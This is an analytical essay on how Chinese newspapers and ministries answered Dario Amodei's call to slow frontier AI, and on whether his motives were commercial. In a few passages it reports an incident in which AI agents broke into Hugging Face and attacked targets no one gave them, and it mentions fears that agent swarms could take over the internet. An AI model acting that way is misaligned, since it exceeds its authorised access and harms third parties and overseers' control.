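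Amodei's fear of being cheated helps explain why he supports both a slowdown and the controls. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha, he warns in the essay that America might limit its own AI substantially because it believed China would do the same, and that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if it then carried on. He therefore insists on strict verification. In his CBS interview he said that everybody should eventually agree on a speed limit, but that the military rewards for getting ahead made this very difficult. He did not know whether it was possible but thought countries should try. Someone who believes this has good reason to keep the controls until there is a deal that inspectors can check. On this view, the controls are insurance against having no agreement, and supporting them is compatible with wanting one.

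Critics can accept all of that and still make a strong case that pressure produces a deal only if the other side can end it by agreeing, and that Amodei has not offered to relax export controls. In his November summary of the plan, the third step had become coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It included no offer of chips in exchange for slowing down. China would have to limit its most advanced models while remaining under the embargo, and would gain only a lower risk of disaster.

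The arms talks are also a weaker precedent for Amodei's plan than they seem, because the United States negotiated once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear missiles. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers when neither side had a decisive advantage. Amodei wants to bargain from a growing lead, and Guancha reports that he wants any global slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term. If Beijing signed such an agreement, it would be promising to stay behind.

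Li's title calls such an offer a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest of honour killed. He expects Washington to invite China into a joint slowdown and to accuse it of shirking responsibility for global safety if it refuses. He argues that if China accepts, the deal would probably depend on testing models, monitoring computing power and outside verification. American companies already have standards for these, which could become the international rules and limit how far China can catch up.

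The commentary's claim that Amodei wants to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" is hard to reconcile with Li's worry, and with Amodei's third step, which is an attempt to bring China in. Li's complaint that China would enter on terms written by somebody else makes sense, but Chinese negotiators could address it by helping to write them. Verification in particular need not serve only the United States, because China would have as much reason to distrust American promises as the United States would have to distrust Chinese ones.

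I would not call Amodei's position contradictory, then, but would call it a poor opening offer.

The plan requires Beijing to value the reduction in risk for its own sake. Beijing has some reason to, since a swarm of agents loose on the internet would damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones, but the plan works only if its leaders think the danger is as close as Amodei does. Containment does not rule out smaller forms of cooperation, which require less of Chinese leaders. In November Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments agreed to it while American chip controls remained in force, though it falls far short of an agreement to slow down.

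### Would excluding China make loss of control more likely?

The commentary's one claim about safety itself is that cutting China out of the global AI industry would greatly raise the costs of trial and error and the danger of losing control. If true, this would be a serious objection to Amodei on his own terms, because his measures would increase a risk they are meant to help manage.

The author does not explain how this would happen, but engineers in two separate industries might each have to discover the same failures for themselves, and Chinese companies that felt besieged might skip tests to catch up. A slowdown without China would also leave out developers whose models people use around the world. The investigation of 18 September cites a report by Hugging Face in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the platform, more than the American share. The figure shows that many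 people would keep using Chinese models whatever American companies agreed among themselves, but downloads measure popularity rather than capability, so it doesn't show that those models are the most dangerous.

Amodei did not ask anyone to withhold safety research or news of accidents from China, however, and METR published its findings on the July break-in publicly. Fewer chips might also mean fewer very powerful systems that could escape control. As for skipped tests, Anthropic had argued in May that a close race makes companies cut corners. Neither side has much evidence about how Chinese laboratories behave under pressure.

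The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Global Times' own July editorial, which held that American barriers do not hold China back. If that is right, more barriers would hardly exclude China, and they would add little danger. The newspaper could argue that trying to exclude China does harm even when it fails, because it destroys trust between engineers and officials who need to talk to one another. That argument is reasonable, but much more modest than the one in the commentary.

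### How the newspaper used its sources

The Global Times's English news report begins its case by saying that the paper "found that Amodei mentioned China 12 times". The count is weak evidence of hostility, because a sentence asking for cooperation with China adds to it as much as one asking for an embargo. The placement of the mentions is more informative. Amodei does not name China when he introduces the risks of AI, gives his two reasons for slowing down or lists his three steps, which refer only to "authoritarian governments". He brings up China later, when he works out how far America can safely slow down. That order is consistent with his having started from a worry about AI and then had to deal with China, though a careful propagandist might have chosen the same order.

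The reporters also write that Amodei described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", but they do not say compared with whom. The phrase makes sense only as a comparison among authoritarian states, which his third step deals with. On that reading, China matters most for an agreement because it is far ahead of the others. Out of context, the phrase sounds like an American chief executive admitting that China leads the world. Amodei cannot have meant that, because one paragraph earlier the report quotes him on how to widen America's lead. A reader could work out the intended comparison from the report, but the reporters do not explain it.

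The report's use of Western media is more misleading. The Global Times refers to "questions from some Western media over his intentions" and cites the BBC, The Atlantic and the Associated Press. By the paper's own account, the BBC was reporting the views of "some observers" and a post by Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Atlantic was describing how sceptics and accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) would dismiss the essay. The Global Times introduces this with "The Atlantic raised similar questions", presenting other people's doubts as the magazine's own. It cites the Associated Press for the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares.

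These passages concern marketing, market power and money, not China, and some of the critics wanted American AI to go faster, which the Global Times was not asking for. The passages support the suspicion that Amodei had a commercial interest in his proposal, but they don't show that Western critics agree with the charge of containment. The report relies on Xiang for that charge, who adds that some American officials share Amodei's wish to hold China back. The reporters give Treasury Secretary Bessent as an example.

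The reporters distort the essay most by what they leave out. They give neither of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, and they do not mention the embedded evaluators or Anthropic's commitment to let them in. They also never say plainly that his main request was for American companies to slow down. The investigation of 18 September is better on this last point, as it quotes his sentence about slowing the pace. But when its reporters describe what Anthropic was doing, they list the contracts and the share sale and again omit the evaluators, the one commitment that would have counted against their conclusion.

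The news report quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who had told CNBC that China was winning the AI race with open-weight models and could catch up with American developers within the year. Its account of Amodei's essay does not mention that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, or that Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for writing the essay.

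## China Daily: the call as a response to Chinese competition

On 16 September the technology site Tom's Hardware published *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026), which quotes China Daily as calling the proposal in Amodei's essay "a response to Chinese competition" and saying that he wanted "to blunt China's AI advance". Morales attributes both phrases to the newspaper, not to a named writer. They may come from an editorial, but foreign reporters often attribute a signed columnist's opinions to the Chinese paper that published them, so the phrases may carry less authority than the headline suggests.

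One phrase describes what prompted the essay and the other its purpose. The claim about purpose is close to the Global Times' containment charge, and Amodei hardly disputes it, since he writes that his measures would slow China's progress. The claim about the cause is harder to check. Chinese state newspapers had been developing the argument since May that Chinese models had become good and cheap enough to threaten Anthropic's business, and that the company had turned to Washington for protection.

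### The argument before September

Tang and Hu (2026) made the charge briefly in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The article appeared on 20 May, six days after Anthropic published its policy paper on China. Tang and Hu added that, whatever Anthropic's motives, true high-tech companies despise the suppression of foreign competitors. They would apparently have objected to the measures even if they had thought Anthropic sincere.

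Ten days later, Liang and Hu (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* that Anthropic had at least three aims: to make its own technology look better by describing Chinese models as dependent on American chips and on distillation, to use political power against its rivals by asking for restrictions, and to win customers abroad by urging Washington to promote American AI there. They also mention that Anthropic advertised for "geopolitical analysts" in March and April, at up to $295,000 a year. The advertisements prove little, because any large company affected by export rules employs people to keep track of those rules. The point about foreign markets is better, since Anthropic would gain those customers whether or not AI is dangerous.

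Hu Dingkun co-wrote both articles. He and Liang had also written *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), about the company's decision to stop serving Chinese-controlled businesses. When Science and Technology Daily published the "anxiety" article online on 10 June, it credited only "Staff Reporters", so an article from May can look like a new one by different writers. The repetition shows that one newspaper had a consistent position, which is weaker evidence than several observers reaching the same conclusion independently.

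China Daily applied similar reasoning to Washington in an editorial of 6 August. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) cited American claims that Beijing was behind local opposition to AI data centres. It also discussed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that had added to doubts about American dominance, and argued that American politicians found it easier to cast China as a malign actor than to face a stronger competitor. Yet American companies, it said, wanted to use that competitor's products. On 4 August, US officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to settle a voluntary framework for AI governance, which exempted Chinese open-weight models from government safety tests. The editorial argued that the exemption left American companies free to use, adapt and distill those models, and that Washington had implicitly admitted the models' importance.

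The exemption is weak evidence for that. A voluntary scheme covers only the companies that agree to it, and Washington may not have expected Moonshot to take part. The editors had a stronger argument about the data centres. The investor Kevin O'Leary alleged on Fox News that Chinese money was funding groups opposing them in Utah. He later admitted that he had no evidence, and Fox apologised on air. Americans do sometimes blame China for unrelated problems, so Chinese editors have some reason to be suspicious when an American executive mentions China.

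The August editorial also acknowledged Chinese weaknesses: slow and expensive chip development, a coming shortage of good training data, and underdeveloped methods for splitting Chinese text into the units a model processes. The editors thought America still led in cloud computing, venture capital and turning new technology into products, and they warned against "mistaking temporary success of one or two models for lasting competitiveness". If the editors were right, Kimi K3 was less of a threat to Anthropic than China Daily implied in September.

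### How a warning could be worth money

The Global Times interviewed two experts for its news report of 14 September, and they gave different explanations of how Anthropic might profit. Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, said that Chinese open-weight models were challenging closed ones such as Claude on cost, performance and appeal to developers. In her view, restricting Chinese companies' access to American models and technology would protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

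Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and even the future of civilisation, he argued, they see its maker as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. Governments then give the company more attention, competitors find it harder to enter the industry, and its valuation rises. These incentives would exist even if China had no AI industry, so Liu's explanation supports the charge of self-interest but not China Daily's claim about what prompted the essay. Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

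The newspaper's investigation of 18 September added two more possibilities. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that if Anthropic's revenue growth weakened, the company could present the weaker growth to investors as "responsible leadership". Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argued that safety tests and outside audits would burden small companies and newcomers more than the leading companies, which can afford them.

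Americans have made much the same accusation. David Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. An opinion piece in the conservative Daily Wire, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, warns America not to "outsource" its AI strategy to Anthropic or treat the company's interests as America's own. Talk of a Chinese threat has also coincided with large contracts for other companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and a $249 million defence deal for Scale AI in 2022.

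A month before the essay, Guancha.cn published a more careful Chinese account, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). In it, Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, says that disagreements among American technology companies stem mainly from their business models and market positions. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, so it wants to keep selling older chips to China. Meta favours open models and doubts that banning Chinese ones would help America. Startups fear rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because by Cai's own account it holds that short-term revenue must not come before America's strategic advantage. But it doesn't sell chips, so export controls don't reduce its sales, and fewer Chinese buyers may leave more chips for it to use.

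### Prices, downloads and the share sale

Anthropic does charge much more than DeepSeek. Science and Technology Daily cited an analysis in which Morph, an American company that tests AI models, compared what businesses pay to use 11 leading models. Generating 50 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than an English word) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable ones from OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The companies' own price lists from the start of December 2025 are consistent with this. A million tokens of output cost $25 with Claude Opus 4.5, $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 42 cents with DeepSeek's V3.2.

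There is also plenty of evidence that people use the cheaper models. The Global Times reported that users had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times by mid-September 2026. In its later investigation, the newspaper reported that developers had made more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. Chinese models often topped the list on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. When reports of possible American restrictions on Chinese models appeared, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the idea, presumably because some relied on those models.

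None of these figures measures how much business Anthropic was losing. Downloading a model is free, and one developer may download dozens without ever considering paying for Claude. Amodei said at Davos in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese company when selling to businesses, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He had an incentive to say so, and he spoke before Kimi K3 was released, but his claim fits poorly with the "anxiety" that Liang and Hu describe. Anthropic's high prices also fit poorly with it, because a company losing customers to cheaper rivals would normally charge less, as Liang and Hu advised Anthropic to do. However, high prices give Anthropic more to lose if a cheap model ever does the same work equally well.

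This makes the planned share sale the best evidence of a commercial motive. Investors who value a company at around $2 trillion are paying for profits they expect many years from now. If Chinese companies give away nearly equivalent models, those profits may never come. Anthropic's large shareholders therefore have a strong financial interest in keeping Chinese models well behind.

The essay's timing is less convincing. It came out the day after the sale plans became public, but also four days after Coxon resigned and less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Preparing a sale of this size takes months, so anything Amodei published in that period would have looked suspicious to someone. It is also odd to raise money by telling investors that your product could become catastrophic and that you want to improve it more slowly, although Liu and Zhang have each suggested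 how this might work.

### Where the commercial explanation fails

Amodei's demands on China predate the competition that supposedly prompted them, since Anthropic had asked for chip controls and complained about distillation well before Kimi K3. Its requests for a slowdown at home are more recent. An earlier Anthropic report, summarised by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan, proposed that leading laboratories jointly slow or pause the training of frontier models, and Amodei made this his main request in September. A company worried about Chinese rivals catching up would have little reason to ask for this. It could have kept building at full speed and asked only for measures against China and help selling American AI abroad, as Anthropic did in May.

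Liu Dian's point about barriers might explain the slowdown as a way to hold back smaller American companies, but Amodei's evaluators and limits are for the few frontier companies. Slowing the leaders would normally help the companies behind them, and it would protect the leaders only if everyone else had to slow down too. Xiao's explanation of the China measures also fits poorly. If Amodei mainly wanted to stop American businesses from switching to cheaper models, he could have asked Washington for a ban on Chinese models, which officials were already discussing. The measures in his essay could weaken future Chinese models, but American companies could keep using Kimi K3.

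Amodei's fear of AI is older still. In 2016, seven years before DeepSeek was founded, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems can do unintended harm. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, an American company, because its pace alarmed them after it released GPT-3 in 2020. Amodei therefore didn't invent the danger in response to Chinese models, though competition may still have played a part in the September call. In January he still thought a slowdown was impossible. He changed his mind over the next eight months, during which both the break-in and the release of Kimi K3 took place.

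Anthropic has also given up revenue for what it describes as its principles. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 it became the only frontier company to refuse all customers with majority owners based in China or other restricted countries, wherever those customers are located. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. In January he called the decision to let Nvidia make AI chips for China "crazy", although Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in his company. The ban and the remark are good evidence that he means what he says about the Chinese government, but weaker evidence that he is sincere about AI.

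Anthropic's dispute with the US government is more relevant here. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, including fully autonomous weapons. President Trump barred it from all federal contracts, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* notes that Washington now considered Anthropic "too woke to be trusted", while Beijing considered it the most hawkish company in AI. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way. But giving up contracts to limit how people use a model is different from building the next model more slowly, and as of September Anthropic had not yet shown that it would slow down.

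Events in the same period are hard to reconcile with Liu's theory of strategic infrastructure. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. Anthropic could not practically check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide. According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several Chinese commentators had already argued that companies stress national security to prove their importance, and thereby strengthen the government's claim to control them. If Amodei was talking up the danger to raise Anthropic's value, by September he had already seen that this could lead to government restrictions that hurt the company.

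Support for the call counts for more when it comes from people with less to gain. Altman and Musk, like Anthropic, sell closed models and benefit if Chinese competitors fall behind. Musk had a further interest because Anthropic was paying his company SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The Global Times mentioned these payments but did not connect them to his support. The support of the 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* counts for more. Many of them presumably own shares in their companies, but nothing in their statement protected those shares from Chinese competitors. Coxon's support counts for more still, because he left the industry altogether.

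The Global Times eventually applied the competition argument so broadly that it no longer explained the call. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September, Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who oppose a slowdown share the same anxiety about China. Both camps do talk about China constantly, but if anxiety about China leads Mike Johnson to reject a moratorium and Amodei to ask for a slowdown, it can't explain why Amodei chose the slowdown, whereas fear of AI can.

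Ding's explanation, that Anthropic holds its views on China as a kind of dogma, fits this record better than China Daily's. A dogmatic company believes what it says, even if it is badly wrong. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance makes the commercial point more cautiously than the newspapers do, writing that the proposals in an earlier Amodei policy essay "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests". The China measures in September overlap with those interests too. This overlap doesn't establish Amodei's motive, because one would expect it whether he sincerely believed that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead or wanted to protect his shares.

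### What a proven motive would change

Whether AI is dangerous has to be judged from evidence about AI, even if a company profits from people's fear of it. If Amodei had published the essay only to raise Anthropic's share price, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, to its own embarrassment, and METR and Redwood Research investigated it.

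People with no stake in Anthropic have issued similar warnings, some of them on behalf of the Chinese government. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes a 2023 speech to the UN Security Council by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador. He said that the world must regulate AI to prevent it from becoming a "runaway wild horse". His speech doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it shows that the fear is not a product of Anthropic's marketing.

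Motive matters where Amodei asks readers to trust his judgement. His forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is his own extrapolation, and so is his claim that restrictions would widen America's lead over three to five years. Readers who suspect a commercial interest should give both less weight until someone without that interest has checked them. That suspicion is also a good reason to have embedded evaluators, provided that Anthropic cannot choose them or dismiss them over their findings.

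Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote on 30 August that countries must jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). That is a sensible test, and Amodei's requests fare differently under it. Embedded evaluators address a security threat and give Anthropic no obvious advantage over a Chinese company. A crackdown on distillation protects Anthropic's investment in its models, and its value for safety depends on whether the copies lack the originals' safeguards. Chip controls could both reduce security threats and protect Anthropic from competition.

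Chinese critics have commercial interests too. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. DeepSeek's business is cheap, open AI, and it had just released a new model, but that is no reason to dismiss his worry that a few companies could end up with most of the world's resources. Liu also expects AI to match his own specialised programming within six months to a year. He keeps working on AI because other companies would carry on without him. Coxon complained about very similar reasoning in America.

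### A steering wheel more than brakes

On 23 September, a week after the Tom's Hardware report, China Daily published a milder response, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), a signed column by Zhou Shuchun, a former editor-in-chief. Zhou describes the American executives' proposal as an attempt "to buy time for risk governance", which fairly summarizes their own explanation. He doesn't begin by asking what they stood to gain. He says the question is "not whether to develop or govern AI", but how to do both well.

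Zhou reports suspicion of commercial motives, but attributes it to Americans. He writes that Vice-President JD Vance called demands for stronger regulation a "Trojan horse", implying that the large AI companies want rules that keep competitors out. He also cites President Trump, who told a technology conference in Los Angeles by telephone that alarm about AI is a "hoax", and a poll in which 61% of Americans opposed building data centres for AI. Zhou presents the essay as part of an argument among Americans, whereas the piece that Morales reported described it as an American move against China.

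Zhou also accepts part of Amodei's case. He writes that worries about AI outpacing human control are "not entirely unfounded", citing the Hugging Face break-in, which the Global Times had left out of its report on the essay. He adds that a Chinese company helped to resolve the crisis. Zhou takes the incident as a sign that frontier models are gradually learning to improve themselves, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The agents attacked targets nobody had given them, but they did not build better versions of themselves, and Amodei treated these as separate dangers.

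The two pieces disagree about substance as well as tone. If Amodei made his proposal to blunt China's advance, the only thing to discuss is how to resist it, but if he identified a real problem and chose the wrong remedy, governments can look for a better one. Zhou's metaphor is also less opposed to Amodei's plan than it sounds. Embedded evaluators and common safety standards are ways of steering, and Amodei wants to slow down because researchers don't yet know how to steer the more powerful systems that are coming.

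China Daily had used this language for some time. A year earlier, *AI ascent calls for people to fasten seat belts* (Zhou, 2025) described the rapid rise of AI, and in March 2026 an expert told the newspaper that good governance meant "putting up road signs" and "installing guardrails", not "stepping on the brakes". The newspaper had treated Anthropic differently when the company's opponent was Washington. In March, *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026) reported that the quarrel over military uses of Claude had exposed the dangers of rapidly militarising AI. In June, Wang and Zhang blamed the American government, not Anthropic, for the loss of the company's most advanced models. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an opinion piece of 10 August, asked whether the leading countries could turn competition into cooperation.

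Zhou's column therefore does not necessarily mean that the newspaper had changed its position in a week. It came out the day before Xi was due at the White House, when an article about governing AI well was more useful to Beijing than another attack on an American executive. It is not known whether anyone asked Zhou to write it that way. A signed column commits the newspaper to less than an editorial would, but Zhou, a former editor-in-chief, probably knew what the leadership would be comfortable reading just before the visit.

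## What China's ministries said

The Chinese government responded to the call for a slowdown on Monday 14 September, nine days before Zhou's column appeared. At the foreign ministry's regular briefing, a Reuters reporter said that Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and that Amodei had argued that a Chinese advantage would threaten American national security. The reporter asked whether the ministry had any comment. The question and the ministry's three-sentence answer are in the official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026).

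Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global AI governance and served no one's interest.

He did not name Amodei, Anthropic or the United States. Nor did he say whether AI companies should slow down, whether Chinese ones would, or what he thought of the chip controls. The question is partly to blame, since it asked only for a comment and left out both the export controls and Amodei's view that a worldwide slowdown needs Beijing. According to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", which he called "the autocratic country with by far the most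 advanced AI capabilities". (The Global Times had printed the end of that phrase without the words "the autocratic country".)

### What "fear-mongering" meant

Guo's Chinese wording is more ambiguous than the English "fear-mongering", which many readers will have taken to mean that Beijing thinks the dangers of AI are made up. He spoke of "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" and did not say who or what the supposed threat was. A report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), includes the slowdown in the question put to Guo and refers to "AI threat narratives" in its headline. In CCTV's version, which the business news site Yicai carried as *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (Yicai, 2026), the reporter asked about American AI companies calling China's AI a threat to the United States. That version leaves out the slowdown, so Guo seems to be complaining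 about people who are afraid of China.

CCTV's reading is probably closer to what Guo meant. Confrontation and vicious competition happen between countries and companies, and the next day Guo talked about stopping AI from getting out of control, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought that danger was invented. But CCTV's summary left out that American executives had asked their own industry to slow down.

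Little in the answer was new. China Daily reported in June that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers. The phrase "open and inclusive" was close to Xi's wording that weekend. At the New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, he had just proposed an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" and promised that China would help set up an open-source AI community for the group's members. Xi was offering to spread Chinese models more widely at a time when Amodei was asking companies to slow down.

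### The second answer

After the next day's briefing, Bloomberg asked China's Foreign Ministry to "clarify and elaborate" on Guo's response to the slowdown calls, and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its possible use in making biological weapons. The ministry added its reply to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026).

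This reply has received much less attention than "fear-mongering" but is more informative. Guo said AI is developing at "incredible speed", so regulators need to judge their rules more carefully and quickly improve the safeguards that keep it under control. He said China gives development and security "equal emphasis" and mentioned a new version of the country's AI safety framework, which the authorities had released the day before.

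Amodei and Guo agree that AI is moving fast and that safeguards have to keep up. Amodei concludes that companies should slow down, while Guo concludes that governments should improve the safeguards sooner. Guo gives no reason to think that safeguards can keep up with AI at its current speed, which Amodei doubts.

Guo said China was improving its laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical rules, and that it aimed for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Both points closely follow Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025. This part of the reply carries more authority because it repeats Xi's established position.

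Guo came closest to an objection at the end of his reply. According to the Chinese text in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), he said that a few countries or companies on their own could hardly produce an effective solution, and that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. This is a criticism of who decides under Amodei's plan, in which American companies and their democratic allies would agree on limits first and approach China afterwards. A government could hold this view and still favour slowing down. In practice, though, going through the UN would probably have much the same effect as a refusal, at least for a while, because nearly two hundred countries are unlikely to agree on limits for frontier models within the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a catastrophe.

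Guo did not address biological weapons, saying only that China works to prevent "abuse and misuse". This was a missed opportunity, because Amodei thought a treaty against such weapons was the one agreement the two countries could probably reach.

### The commerce ministry was talking about something else

Stan also reported a much angrier official quotation on 14 September, saying that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry did say something very similar, but not about the essay, which did not exist yet.

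On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint notice accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and advising American companies on how to defend themselves. The commerce ministry's full reply, *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), was online by 21:41 Beijing time on Wednesday 9 September. Amodei's essay came out about three days later, at 22:00 Beijing time on Saturday. The further proof of "technological hegemony" in the Chinese sentence is the American notice.

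Stan cites the Global Times news report of 14 September, which correctly places the ministry's statement "just days before" the essay. But the report also mentions that Amodei wanted Washington to crack down on distillation, so a hurried reader could easily take the ministry's statement as a response to the essay. Stan's article complains that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy, but the commerce ministry was answering the American government. When Reuters asked the foreign ministry about the blog post, Guo would not name its author.

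The statement contains several of the charges that the newspapers would soon make against Amodei. The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said that American development reports, which the statement does not identify, disclosed heavy distillation of Chinese models. The spokesperson concluded that Washington's complaints showed "anxiety" and double standards, and said the United States had tied the interests of individual companies and investors to national security by having its security agencies issue the notice. The spokesperson also accused certain American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting sweeping regional restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry named no company, but the description fits Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned businesses.

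Xinhua's English summary, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), keeps the references to hegemony and anxiety but omits the sentences about company interests and user agreements. It also includes the ministry's closing offer of "constructive and professional discussions" on AI and its threat of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

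### Did anyone say that China would not slow down?

Foreign reports soon said that China had rejected a slowdown. Darth Sahara's *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026) told Russian readers that the ministry saw no reason for a pause and would continue "open, inclusive" development. The part about development is a fair paraphrase of Guo, but the transcript does not include the claim that there was no reason for a pause. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) went further, reporting that both presidents "have rejected the idea". It quoted a social media post in which Trump said that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but its only evidence for Xi's position was Guo's line about fear-mongering.

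Neither of Guo's answers contains a refusal to slow AI development, and neither does the commerce ministry's statement. Reuters and Bloomberg both gave him a chance to say that China would continue at full speed, but he didn't. He also didn't say that China might slow down, but nobody had asked him that directly, so his silence shouldn't be taken as a sign that China is willing to.

The scientist Gao Wen gave the bluntest Chinese refusal at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). The state seeks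 his advice, but he can't commit the government. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls the speakers "leaders" in its headline but experts in its summary.

The other evidence is China's existing policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though it doesn't define how to measure this. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have become an "intelligent" economy and society. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for carrying out AI Plus in full and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications.

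These targets measure how widely people use AI, whereas Amodei wants to limit how quickly the most powerful models improve. They therefore don't prove that China cannot slow down, although people often cite them as proof. China could reach 90% by deploying its existing models in factories and phones, without training a more dangerous one. AI Plus also calls for better foundation models and more computing power, but it sets no comparable numerical target for either. The government could in principle agree to limit the few largest training runs and still meet its published goals.

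The claim that China would not slow down is an inference from adoption targets, Xi's promotion of open models, Guo's preference for better safeguards and his failure to endorse the call. It is probably correct for the near term. A government with plans like these would need a strong reason to hold its companies back, and Amodei had proposed continuing the chip embargo. But China had not publicly refused to slow down, so Xi, unlike Trump, could have discussed a slowdown at the summit without reversing himself.

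### What officials left to the newspapers

In their statements, the ministries did not repeat the Global Times' main charges, that the essay was a plan to contain China and a "Cold War playbook", or China Daily's claim that Chinese competition had prompted Amodei to write it. They also did not question whether he was sincere about safety. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports the closest official criticism, an essay published on 13 September in which a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He was referring to the United States, but not clearly to Amodei, whose own essay was less than a day old.

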